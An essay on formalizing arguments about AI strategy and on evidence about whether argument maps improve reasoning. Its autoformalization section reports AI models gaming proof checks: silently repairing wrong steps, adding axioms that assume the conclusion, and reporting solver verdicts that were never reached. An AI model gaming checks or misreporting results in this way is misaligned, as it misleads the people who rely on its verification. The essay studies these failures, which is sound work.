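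The rest of the text can help show which reading the author meant. If the author elsewhere calls some advanced system harmless, that rules out the "all" reading. When the text doesn't settle the question, an analyst can publish both versions, mark every addition, and ask the author. If the additions aren't marked, a charitable analyst may correct a mistake that critics ought to see.

### Exact symbols for vague words

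In ordinary logic a symbol either applies to something or doesn't, but "in control" has borderline cases. Let K(m) mean "people are in control when AI makes m% of the important decisions":

- K(0)
- For every whole number m from 0 to 99, if K(m), then K(m + 1).
- Therefore, K(100)

A prover would verify this argument at once, even though its conclusion is that people are still in control when AI makes all the important decisions. The if-then premise looks harmless because a single percentage point never seems enough to make people lose control. Philosophers have known this kind of paradox since antiquity, usually in a version about grains of sand.

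Defenders of formalizing can reply that the vagueness was already there and that the proof shows somebody has to decide what the term covers. An analyst might define "in control" as "a named person can switch the system off within a minute". This is precise, but it may no longer be what the author cared about. If hospitals and power grids depended on an AI system, people might be able to switch it off but never dare to. They would be in control by the definition, but probably not in the sense OpenAI means when it says people should remain in control of the future.

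The word "aligned" causes similar trouble. One premise in the case for agreed limits is that AI far beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned. If an analyst defines "aligned" to include staying under human control, an aligned AI cannot be beyond human control, and the premise is false by definition. Using separate symbols for "aligned" and "controlled" is safer, with a premise connecting them only if the author would accept it.

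### Arguments with exceptions

The person who said that advanced AI systems seek power probably meant neither "all" nor "some", but that they generally do. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that most everyday reasoning is like this and that deductive form distorts it. His best-known example is that Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably Harry is a British subject. Toulmin would divide the argument about AI into six parts:

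- Claim: the next advanced AI system will be dangerous.
- Data: it is an advanced AI system.
- Warrant (the rule that allows the step): advanced AI systems generally seek power, which makes them dangerous.
- Backing (the support for the rule): tests of earlier systems, for instance.
- Qualifier: presumably.
- Rebuttal: unless its developers have trained the tendency out of it.

Rewriting the warrant as "All advanced AI systems seek power" would drop the last two parts and blur the difference between a rule and the evidence for it. Toulmin thought that standards for good backing vary between fields, and that a judge and a physicist are right to ask for different things. He also thought law was a better model for logic than mathematics is.

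Later informal logicians sorted everyday arguments by type. Douglas Walton and his colleagues described about 60 types, each with its own critical questions. One type is the appeal to an expert, as in "A leading AI researcher says superintelligence is near, so it probably is." Someone checking only for deductive validity would ask none of the critical questions for this type, which include whether forecasting is part of the researcher's expertise, whether other experts agree, and what evidence the opinion is based on.

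Formalists answered with systems such as ASPIC+, whose defeasible rules allow exceptions. Under these rules, unlike in deductive logic, adding a premise can remove a conclusion. Toulmin's warrant becomes a defeasible rule, his rebuttal becomes an undercutting attack, and "presumably" means that the conclusion is accepted for now.

Defeasible rules answer the complaint about form, but only partly answer the complaint about standards. A rule that holds 99% of the time looks the same as one that holds 60%, unless the analyst adds preferences or probabilities. Someone who knows the field still has to judge whether the rule is any good.

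Ryu and colleagues instead use a connecting premise, which keeps the logic deductive and moves all the uncertainty into one line. That line has to cover both a guess based on one dog and a careful study of thousands. Their method at least marks the step as uncertain, whereas an earlier version of their software misrepresented 80.6% of inductive arguments, which generalize from cases, as deductive.

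### What a proof checker checks

Language models have made the logical part of this work much faster. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model. Around 45% came with code for the proof assistant Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third came with formal proofs. Anthropic's AI agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September, and by November they could do it in 30 hours.

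*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates the time saved in formalizing another OpenAI paper, which is 166 pages long. An old rule of thumb was that formalizing a textbook page takes 40 hours. If a research page takes 20 times as long, formalizing the paper by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, whereas OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Proving that a conclusion follows from five premises about AI is trivial by comparison.

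However, Lean's proof checker only verifies that a proof establishes its formal statement. It doesn't compare that statement with the prose. Xena gives the example of a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The attempt uses Lean's "natural numbers", which include zero. The resulting statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

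A mistake that makes a formal statement impossible to prove would come to light when the proof failed, but one that makes the statement too easy goes unnoticed because the proof succeeds. Code can also prove something other than the main result. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

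Reading the formal statement can take a lot of work. The startup Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the software proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

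That kind of evidence is worth much less for arguments about AI strategy. In mathematics, the prover has to start from accepted axioms, whereas an analyst of a strategy argument chooses the premises and can always add one that makes the conclusion follow. Mathematicians also have Mathlib, a library of definitions that human experts have checked, but there is no such library for "control" or "power". *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) agrees that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but warns that formalizing everything in a hurry could do lasting damage even in mathematics.

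### How often translations go wrong

Translating prose into a formal language by AI is called autoformalization. To test it, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, broke each of 178 advanced theorems into simpler statements, which they call shadows. For a theorem T with shadows S₁ to Sₖ, they made sure that

T ⇔ S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₖ

For example, "if A, then both B and C" has the shadows "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". An AI's version passes if it implies every shadow, which rules out versions that are too weak, and if the shadows together imply it, which rules out versions that are too strong.

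The best system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, produced code that Lean accepted for 61.8% of the theorems, but only 11.2% of its outputs passed the shadow test. The test's results matched expert judgments 98.8% of the time, compared with only 17.8% for Lean's acceptance.

*FORMALTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested translation and proof separately, using 143 results from recent computer science papers. Claude Opus 5 proved 28.7% of the statements when experts supplied the formal version, but translated only 11.2% of the claims correctly. The measure probably understates translation accuracy, because it can reject a correct statement that is worded differently from the experts' version.

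Better tools help a great deal. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, found that Anthropic's coding agent preserved the meaning of 41.9% of a set of research-level theorems when formalizing them on its own, and 79.8% when using their software. Progress has been fast since the summer, and independent experts told Quanta Magazine that they were satisfied with Axiom's formalizations. But Jana and colleagues point out that even for Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians supplied the formal statement that the AI had to prove.

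Formalizing an argument can hide its errors. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, altered 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions to make each one wrong. Many of the eight AI systems they tested turned wrong steps into provable statements, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction. In one case, a step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, and they had changed the correct answer from 45 to 51. A system called Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption was contradictory, and any conclusion followed from it, including the wrong answer.

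The specialized translation systems repaired wrong steps more than general-purpose models such as Claude did. The system that translated correct steps best was also the most likely to repair wrong ones on the harder problems. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training that rewards provable statements causes this.

*LeanSide* (2026) found a similar pattern in students' own proofs. Experts judged that the system misrepresented about 2% of correct steps (18 of 1,038) but about 19% of incorrect ones (22 of 117). Often a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the step as written, so the system kept revising it until the slip was gone. It also turned some vague steps into stronger claims than the students had meant.

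Silent correction means charitably repairing an argument while formalizing it, without recording the repair. This is the worst error for anyone trying to find the weak point in an argument about AI, because it removes what they are looking for. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) proposes that a faithful translation should instead show where an argument has a gap.

### Ordinary arguments

Arguments in everyday English leave a translator even more freedom, because few of their terms have fixed definitions. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 short logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They found no systematic cheating when a model translated and proved in a single pass. The models usually admitted failure, even after a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

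The results changed when the models had to finalize the translation before proving the conclusion. GPT-5 added axioms at the proof stage 107 times in 909 runs. Of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analyzed, 59 assumed the conclusion and 12 introduced a contradiction. Lean accepts proofs that rely on such axioms, but those proofs are worthless.

One problem included the premise that a person had won at a certain place. The task was to decide whether they had won at the event held there, which requires another premise connecting the place to the event. GPT-5 translated the sentence faithfully, got stuck and added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the place as the event, which removed the need for the extra premise. Comparing the two stages reveals GPT-5's addition, but only someone who checks the translation against the English would notice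 DeepSeek-R1's error. A language model acting as judge missed another DeepSeek-R1 error, in which "a design by Max" became a design that Max adores.

Contradictions can also come from the original argument. In seven of the problems, the English premises were inconsistent, so the models could prove both the conclusion and its denial. Running a model finder on the premises first, as researchers do with arguments for God's existence, guards against this. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that as AI systems get better at finding shortcuts, they may also exploit contradictions in the proof software.

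Contracts are closer to a policy debate than logic puzzles are. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) re-examined 400 inferences from confidentiality agreements that earlier annotators had labelled by ordinary legal reading. Of the inferences labelled as following from the agreements, 71 did not follow under strict logic. One agreement covered all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". It doesn't strictly follow that the agreement covers spoken information without the added premise that speech is a form of disclosure. Few people would object to that premise, but trained annotators disagreed about 19% of the cases, mostly over whether a conclusion needed an extra assumption.

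When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the contracts directly, in 20.3% of all cases it wrongly answered that a conclusion followed. When it translated the contracts into logic and a solver gave the verdict, the rate fell to 3.9%. But for the other four models in the study, the solver's verdicts were less accurate overall than the models' direct answers, often because the translation lacked something needed to derive a conclusion that did follow. All five models also sometimes reported verdicts that the solver had not reached.

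### Letting a model reconstruct the argument

Ryu and colleagues, who include Betz, have gone furthest in automating reconstruction. Their software has a language model write out the premises, translates them into logic, and uses a solver to check validity. A model then judges whether the result is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If any check fails, the software tries again, though it lets arguments with a formal fallacy remain invalid. The table compares its reconstructions with those of other methods. The last column shows how often a judge found the other method's version more faithful, excluding ties.

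| Method | Valid | More faithful than the new software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2, at highest effort | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| Their earlier software | 100% | 21.4% |
| The new software | 100% | |

The earlier software produced only valid arguments and was by far the least faithful. Its mistakes included turning a claim about one medicine into a claim about all medicines. The new version also produces only valid arguments but is hardly more faithful than simply asking GPT-5.2. The judge was a language model that agreed with a human expert on 89.2% of a sample of comparisons, so such a small lead means little.

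About 41% of the premises in the 3,175 reconstructions were implicit in the original text, so a reader who trusts such a tool relies on the model for a large part of the argument. The same is true of the claims that Koçak and colleagues' models supplied for podcast guests. Meyer's extraction system may instead leave out links that a human reader would understand.

Picking out what the author did say is also hard. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) reports adequate reconstructions but persistent trouble identifying the parts of an argument. Betz's smaller model learned to write valid arguments, but not while also marking where each claim appeared in the source. When he gave it a text that cited falling crime figures as evidence for school uniforms, it produced premises about bullying and belonging, then concluded that uniforms deter crime. When he asked for the missing link,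 it added that a positive school environment contributes to a safer one. This premise is informative, but the argument still isn't valid and still omits the crime figures.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, suggests, "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." For an argument about AI strategy, the question may be only half a page long, which makes it far easier to read than 5,600 lines of definitions. It is hard to know whether the question means what the author meant, but the author can help check that.

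A version of the shadow test could check this. A prover can derive simple consequences from the formal premises, and the author can say which ones they accept. For example, "Every advanced AI system seeks power" implies that an advanced system built only to translate poetry would seek power. If the author doesn't believe that, the premise misstates their view. The author can also list claims they consider part of their view, and the prover can check whether the formal version implies them.

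## Do argument maps improve reasoning or change beliefs?

Even an accurate argument map helps a debate only if people reason better with it or change their minds because of it. Either can happen without the other. For example, someone could get better at spotting missing premises without changing any opinions. Most of the research is about reasoning, and much of it comes from college courses.

### Courses built around maps

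In the late 1990s, a group at the University of Melbourne began teaching critical thinking by having students map arguments with software. In the most common exercise, students read a short text and mapped its argument, which can be hard even for philosophers. They took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, a standard test, at the start and end of the semester, and the better of their two scores counted toward their grade so that they would make an effort. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder 2015) reports that scores rose by about 20%.

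Researchers compare gains on different tests by using an effect size:

d = (difference between two averages) / (standard deviation of the scores)

The two averages can come from one group before and after a course, or from two different groups. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so the Melbourne gain of 0.87 counts as large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means the average person in the higher-scoring group does better than about 79% of the other group.

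To see whether this was unusual, van Gelder and his colleagues pooled 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester courses that used mapping. The table compares the result with estimates from other reviews.

| What students did | Average gain (d) |
|---|---|
| One semester of college | 0.11 |
| A college course in critical thinking of any kind | 0.34 |
| A critical thinking course with mapping | about 0.7 |
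| The 15 courses that used mapping most intensively | 0.85 |

A later review of critical thinking instruction for learners from elementary school to adulthood found an average effect of 0.30, according to TUM Clearinghouse (2023). So the mapping courses appear to do about twice as well as other teaching.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the students who learned mapping and those who did not were in different studies, often at different colleges, and may have differed in motivation or in the quality of their teachers. Van Gelder wrote that, as of 2015, nobody had run a large randomized trial.

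The measured effect also depends on the test. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, point out that the two forms of the California test differ in difficulty and share some questions. In studies where students also took the Logical Reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the effects were only a third as large on the LSAT. A third of 0.7 is about 0.23, which is less than the table gives for an ordinary critical thinking course. This doesn't show that mapping is worse, since the figure for ordinary courses might also shrink on the LSAT, but it does show that 0.7 can't be taken at face value.

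### A seminar at Princeton

Cullen and colleagues tested students with actual LSAT questions. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's defense of abortion. They worked in groups of two or three, did problem sets on their own, and revised their maps after detailed comments from the instructors. The comparison group was 56 other first-year students, most of whom had wanted to take the seminar but couldn't get a place.

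The seminar students answered on average 2.6 more questions correctly at the end of the semester than at the start, while the comparison group gained about 0.5. The difference is an effect size of 0.71, which Cullen and colleagues say is roughly the gap between the median scores at a top-10 and a top-30 law school.

Admissions decided who got into the seminar, so this was not a randomized trial. The seminar students also started with slightly lower scores, 15.9 against 17.4, which left them more room to improve. Adjusting for this reduces the seminar's advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5, which is still a worthwhile gain.

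A second comparison used essays. Fifteen seminar students and 44 students from a large philosophy lecture course wrote on the same topics after the same reading. A grader who didn't know who had written each essay scored the seminar students higher on structure, accuracy and understanding, with an overall effect of 0.87. This is useful evidence because essays are closer to real academic work than a multiple-choice test. However, the seminar group was small, and its teachers had given students far more individual attention than a lecture course can.

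### Maps or practice?

That attention is the main difficulty in interpreting all these results. The Princeton students spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets and three hours in class, or around 100 hours over 12 weeks. That is more than the median skeptic spent on the adversarial collaboration about AI risk. Cullen and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the maps and how much from intensive work on arguments.

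The Melbourne group believed that practice mattered more than the mapping software. In *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, van Gelder (2006) calls lots of practice the first and most important ingredient of the method, and the software, which is meant to improve that practice, the second. He predicts that students who do a negligible amount of practice will make negligible gains, and complains that other colleges tried the maps, did too little practice and got disappointing results.

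Argument maps may well help only after enough practice, but this makes the case for them hard to test, because any disappointing result can be blamed on too little practice. A fair test would give two groups the same amount of practice, one with maps and the other without.

In *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2011) divided 81 psychology students into a group that learned mapping, a group that learned to write hierarchical outlines, and a control group. An outline also shows which claims support which, but uses indented text instead of boxes and arrows. After eight weeks, both the mapping and outlining groups did better than the controls on inductive reasoning. The mapping group also did better than the controls on evaluating arguments, and the outlining group did better than the controls on analyzing them. The mapping and outlining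 groups did not differ significantly from each other.

With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. A standard rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

people needed in each group ≈ 16 / d²

With 27 students in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.77, so it could have missed a moderate advantage of maps over outlines. But the result also gives no reason to think that drawing a map adds anything to the practice of working out an argument's structure.

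A second trial, reported in *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2012), had 74 participants. Students who took an eight-week online course based on mapping improved more than students who took no course, both overall and in analyzing arguments. Because the comparison group received no teaching, the trial doesn't show whether mapping itself caused the improvement.

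Maps seem to help people remember an argument. *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) reports three experiments in which students who read or drew maps recalled more of an argument immediately afterward. Some of them studied the claim that computers can think, adapted from Horn's maps of that debate. Better memory is useful in a dispute with hundreds of arguments, but it doesn't guarantee that people will judge those arguments correctly.

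Research has grown since then but has not settled the question. *Charting the field*, a review published in November 2025, covers 45 studies of argument maps in higher education. It describes the results as encouraging but the controlled evidence as still limited. It also describes a full meta-analysis, which would combine the results statistically, as impractical because the studies might be few and use very different methods.

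The students in the classroom studies most likely improved because they spent months practicing how to take arguments apart, and because maps are a good way to practice. Someone who spends ten minutes looking at a finished map of the AI debate doesn't get that practice, so these results give little reason to expect their reasoning to improve.

### Teams of intelligence analysts

Software that people use to work on a problem has larger effects than courses do. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, ran a program called CREATE to improve analysts' reasoning. IARPA hoped that structured techniques could reveal the logic of an analysis and its unstated assumptions, as do people who formalize arguments about AI. It paid four university teams to build software for groups of analysts, and the program ended in February 2020.

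In BARD, one of the four systems, people who never meet build a Bayesian network together, with arrows that show what causes what. Each person sees the others' anonymous work and can revise their own, while a facilitator guides the group toward agreement.

The network is meant to prevent mistakes that people make when several pieces of evidence are connected. Suppose a lawn is wet if and only if it has rained or someone has run the sprinkler. The chance of rain is 30% and the chance that the sprinkler was on is 20%, independently of the rain. The lawn is then wet with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. Someone who sees a wet lawn should raise the probability for the sprinkler:

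P(sprinkler | wet) = 0.20 / 0.44 ≈ 45%

If they then learn that it rained, the probability should return to 20%, because the rain fully explains the wet lawn. People often don't lower it enough, but the software does so automatically.

Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 teams using BARD or to work alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks, the participants solved three problems, including one of the wet-lawn kind and one in which two pieces of evidence were not independent. The BARD teams did better on all three, with effects between 1.4 and 2.2. (These are Glass's Δ, which divides by the standard deviation of the control group alone.)

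The effects are very large, but they might not carry over to AI strategy. BARD's makers ran the experiment and designed its problems around mistakes that a Bayesian network prevents. They also compared teams with individuals, so part of the advantage may have come from working together. An earlier experiment with individuals, described in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, is more informative about the networks themselves. It compared people who used BARD's software and training with people who had only general training in probability. Korb and colleagues report an effect size of 0.8, which is still large.

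The problems also stated every probability that participants needed, so that there would be an uncontroversial right answer. In the dispute over AI, people disagree about the probabilities themselves. Korb and his colleagues compare a Bayesian network to a calculator, which gives correct answers only if people enter the right numbers. BARD could help somebody who multiplies the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises and forgets that the premises may have a common cause, but it couldn't settle whether alignment is hard.

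IARPA had planned an independent test of all four systems. It relied on volunteers who were paid little, and so many dropped out, whichever system they were using, that the testers stopped early with no usable data. The BARD experiment succeeded partly because its participants were properly paid. Projects that ask busy people to formalize their views on AI are likely to have a similar problem with dropout.

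Another system, SWARM, came from the University of Melbourne. Its users draft a report together on a wiki-style platform, using a technique called Contending Analyses. According to *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020), groups of professional analysts on the platform wrote better-reasoned reports than analysts using their organizations' normal methods, with an effect size of 1.37. The people who built the platform ran this test as well.

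SWARM's teams wrote prose and BARD's teams built networks, yet both did far better than their comparison groups. The two effects can't be ranked because the tasks and comparisons differed. But together they suggest that formal structure may not be the main cause of the improvement. Working in a group, seeing other people's reasoning and revising a draft could explain much of it. In *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning*, Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2021) also argue for a more flexible technique.

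In April 2020, about 100 researchers from eight Australian universities used SWARM for three weeks to compare ways of relaxing the country's COVID-19 restrictions, and delivered their report to the health minister. This shows that a large group can use such a platform under pressure, but not whether the platform improved the report.

### A structure that may not help

Some structured methods fail. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and records how well each piece fits each hypothesis. The method is meant to stop people from seeking only evidence that confirms their favorite hypothesis. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that several intelligence communities promote it although it has had little testing.

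Tests of analysis of competing hypotheses have been discouraging so far. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that analysts who had just learned the method gave less coherent and slightly less accurate probabilities than colleagues from the same cohort who had not. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied 50 analysts and found that those using the method were less likely to consider base rates, meaning how common each possibility was before any evidence came in. Whitesmith (2019) found that the method didn't reduce confirmation bias, though it is meant to.

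A likely reason is that the table has no place for base rates and treats each piece of evidence separately, so an analyst may count two reports from the same source as independent. A Bayesian network can represent both base rates and the dependence between pieces of evidence. The same problem could arise in a table of arguments for and against a halt to AI development, where competition between companies might appear in five rows and look like five separate reasons.

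### A border wall in three formats

All these experiments measured how well people reason. In *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, Cullen and Sharma instead tested whether a map makes people fairer to an argument they dislike. They suspected that prose is so hard to follow that readers substitute their own crude summary, and that their biases enter through that summary.

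North Americans recruited online gave their views on building a wall along the US-Mexico border. They then read an argument for the wall, either as prose or as a map with the same content. A bonus for answering comprehension questions correctly encouraged them to read carefully. Afterward they judged how intelligent the argument was and gave their views again.

Opponents of the wall thought the argument less intelligent than supporters did when they read it as prose, but prior views did not predict the judgment among people who saw it as a map. Opponents who saw the map rated the argument higher than opponents who read the prose, with an effect of 0.63.

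To test whether the map's effect came simply from diagrams looking clever, Cullen and Sharma made a third version that looked like the map but had its claims in the wrong places, so that it no longer contained an argument. Opponents of the wall rated this jumbled map 3.6 on average and supporters rated it 4.8, much the same pattern as with the prose. So the effect seems to come from seeing how the claims fit together.

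Opinions about the wall itself changed much less. On a scale from 1 to 7, opponents' support rose by 0.28 points after the map and 0.06 after the prose. The difference has an effect size of 0.42, with a confidence interval that reaches zero.

Judging from its statistics, this pilot study had about 190 people in the comparison of map and prose, and fewer than 90 with the jumbled map. Cullen and Sharma also measured many things, including how happy people felt about the wall, how morally bad they thought its supporters were, and whether the results depended on scores on a test of reflective thinking. With that many comparisons, a few are likely to look significant by chance. Cullen and Sharma planned to repeat the study with other arguments before drawing firmer conclusions, which seems right for a result this surprising.

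If this result holds up, it would matter for the AI debate even without a change in opinions. A supporter of a halt who sees that the case for building is intelligent may be easier to negotiate with than one who thinks its advocates are stupid or corrupt. But a map should not make every argument look better, and because the pilot used only one argument, nobody can tell whether readers became fairer or just more generous.

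### Summaries and explanations

Simpler aids have done less well. In *Towards Healthy Engagement with Online Debates*, Rieger, Shaheen and colleagues (2022) showed 212 people an online debate with 18 contributions on a subject they felt strongly about, such as capital punishment or school uniforms. Some also saw a summary of the main arguments on each side and a message suggesting that they read it. For some of them, the message was tailored to the kind of persuasion they were most susceptible to. The researchers then tested whether participants remembered the arguments against their own view.

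Neither the summary nor the tailored message made a detectable difference. Participants also showed no bias in what they remembered, so the summary had none to correct. The experiment used lists rather than maps and measured memory, so it doesn't contradict the border wall study. It does suggest that just making the other side's points easier to find may achieve little.

One well-known idea is that people hold extreme views partly because they overestimate how well they understand policies. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* by asking Americans to explain step by step how policies such as a flat tax or a carbon trading scheme would work. Afterward, participants said they understood the policies less well than they had thought. Their positions also moved closer to the middle of a seven-point scale, from an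 average of 1.41 points away to 1.28.

In a second experiment, some participants instead listed their reasons for supporting or opposing the policy, and their positions did not change. In a third, people with strong views were less likely to donate a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group after explaining the policy than after listing reasons. Fernbach and colleagues think people can draw on values or hearsay when they list reasons, but explaining a policy forces them to notice what they don't know.

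If this were right, it would count against argument maps, which mostly record reasons. It would be better to ask a supporter of a halt to explain how inspectors would find a hidden data center, or to ask Amodei to explain how one company's good practices spread to its rivals.

But two attempts to reproduce the effect failed, according to FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a public atlas of replications. In 2021 Crawford and Ruscio reported three close, preregistered replications, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. In 2023 Walker and colleagues reported a larger study that found the opposite effect. People who had put their understanding of a policy into words held more extreme positions. The original shift was also only 0.13 points, so it is safest to assume that explaining a policy doesn't reliably moderate people's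 views. Asking people to explain mechanisms may still be worthwhile, because it can expose a missing premise even if they don't change their minds.

### Aiming at the crux

A more promising approach, close to looking for a crux, is to find out which belief a person's attitude depends on and then challenge that belief. In *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), language models asked people about issues they cared deeply about and identified a "focal belief" that each person described as central to their attitude. The experimenters then randomly assigned each person to read a factual argument against the focal belief, an argument against another relevant belief the person hadn't mentioned, or a placebo text.

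Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they targeted, and the effect lasted at least a week. But attitudes changed more, and for longer, when the argument was against the focal belief. This may explain why fact-checking often corrects people's beliefs without changing their opinions, since those opinions may not depend on the facts it corrects.

This is the best evidence from these experiments that finding someone's crux is worth the effort, but nobody in them mapped or formalized any arguments. Participants said what mattered to them, and a language model wrote the rebuttal.

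The experiments also measured persuasion. A language model can write a persuasive case against a true belief as well as a false one, so knowing someone's crux also helps anyone who wants to mislead them. In a good-faith discussion, both people look for cruxes, as Sabien recommends, and either may turn out to be wrong.

### An evening at Harvard

At least one study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), has measured how people's views on AI risk changed at a public event. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case he and Yudkowsky make in their book. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of the roughly 180 people in the audience, 89 completed a survey both before and after the event.

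Survey respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

How much people changed depended on how much they already knew:

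| Had heard of the arguments before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.) The last row should carry little weight, since it reflects two people.

People also became more confident in their answers, and those whose estimates rose tended to gain the most confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were really updating their beliefs. It may be, but people would probably also feel more confident if the speaker's skill, rather than the argument, had persuaded them.

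There was no control group, the speaker co-wrote the paper, and his audience was already very worried. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so agreement had little room to rise, and it was 96% afterward. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the organizers wanted, though the survey was anonymous.

The study also doesn't show which part of the case persuaded people. Someone might have raised their estimate because they came to think that developers can't choose an AI's goals, or that a superintelligence would be impossible to stop, or just because Soares seemed to know what he was talking about. Asking participants for the probability of each premise would have distinguished these possibilities with little extra effort.

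The pattern in the table is still plausible. Newcomers can change their minds in an hour because most of the arguments are new to them. People who have followed the debate for years already know the arguments, and eight weeks of discussion in the adversarial collaboration barely changed their views.

### The experiment that would answer the question

None of these studies randomly assigned people with firm views on AI strategy to read an argument as prose, a map or a list of premises. A simple experiment could have participants read the case for building powerful AI, or the case for a halt, as ordinary prose, an outline, a map or a jumbled map. Comparing the map with the outline would test whether boxes and arrows add anything to a clear structure, and comparing it with the jumbled map would test whether people are only impressed by diagrams.

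The experimenters would need to measure reasoning and belief separately. To measure reasoning, they could remove a premise that the argument needs and see who notices, or ask participants which premise a critic would have to deny. To measure belief, they could ask participants how probable each premise is and what they think of the policy, before reading, immediately afterward and a month later. They should also include some flawed arguments, which people should find less convincing if maps improve judgment. If they used only good arguments, they could mistake gullibility for open-mindedness.

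Finding enough people would be the hard part. By the rule of thumb above, detecting an effect on opinions as large as the one in the border wall pilot, 0.42, would take about 90 people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take 400 in each group, or 1,600 for all four formats. The adversarial collaboration had 22 participants. If they had been split into two groups of 11, the study could have reliably detected only an effect of about 1.2 or more, far larger than any effect on opinions in these studies. Having each person read several arguments in different formats would reduce the number needed, since the experimenters could compare each person's responses across formats.
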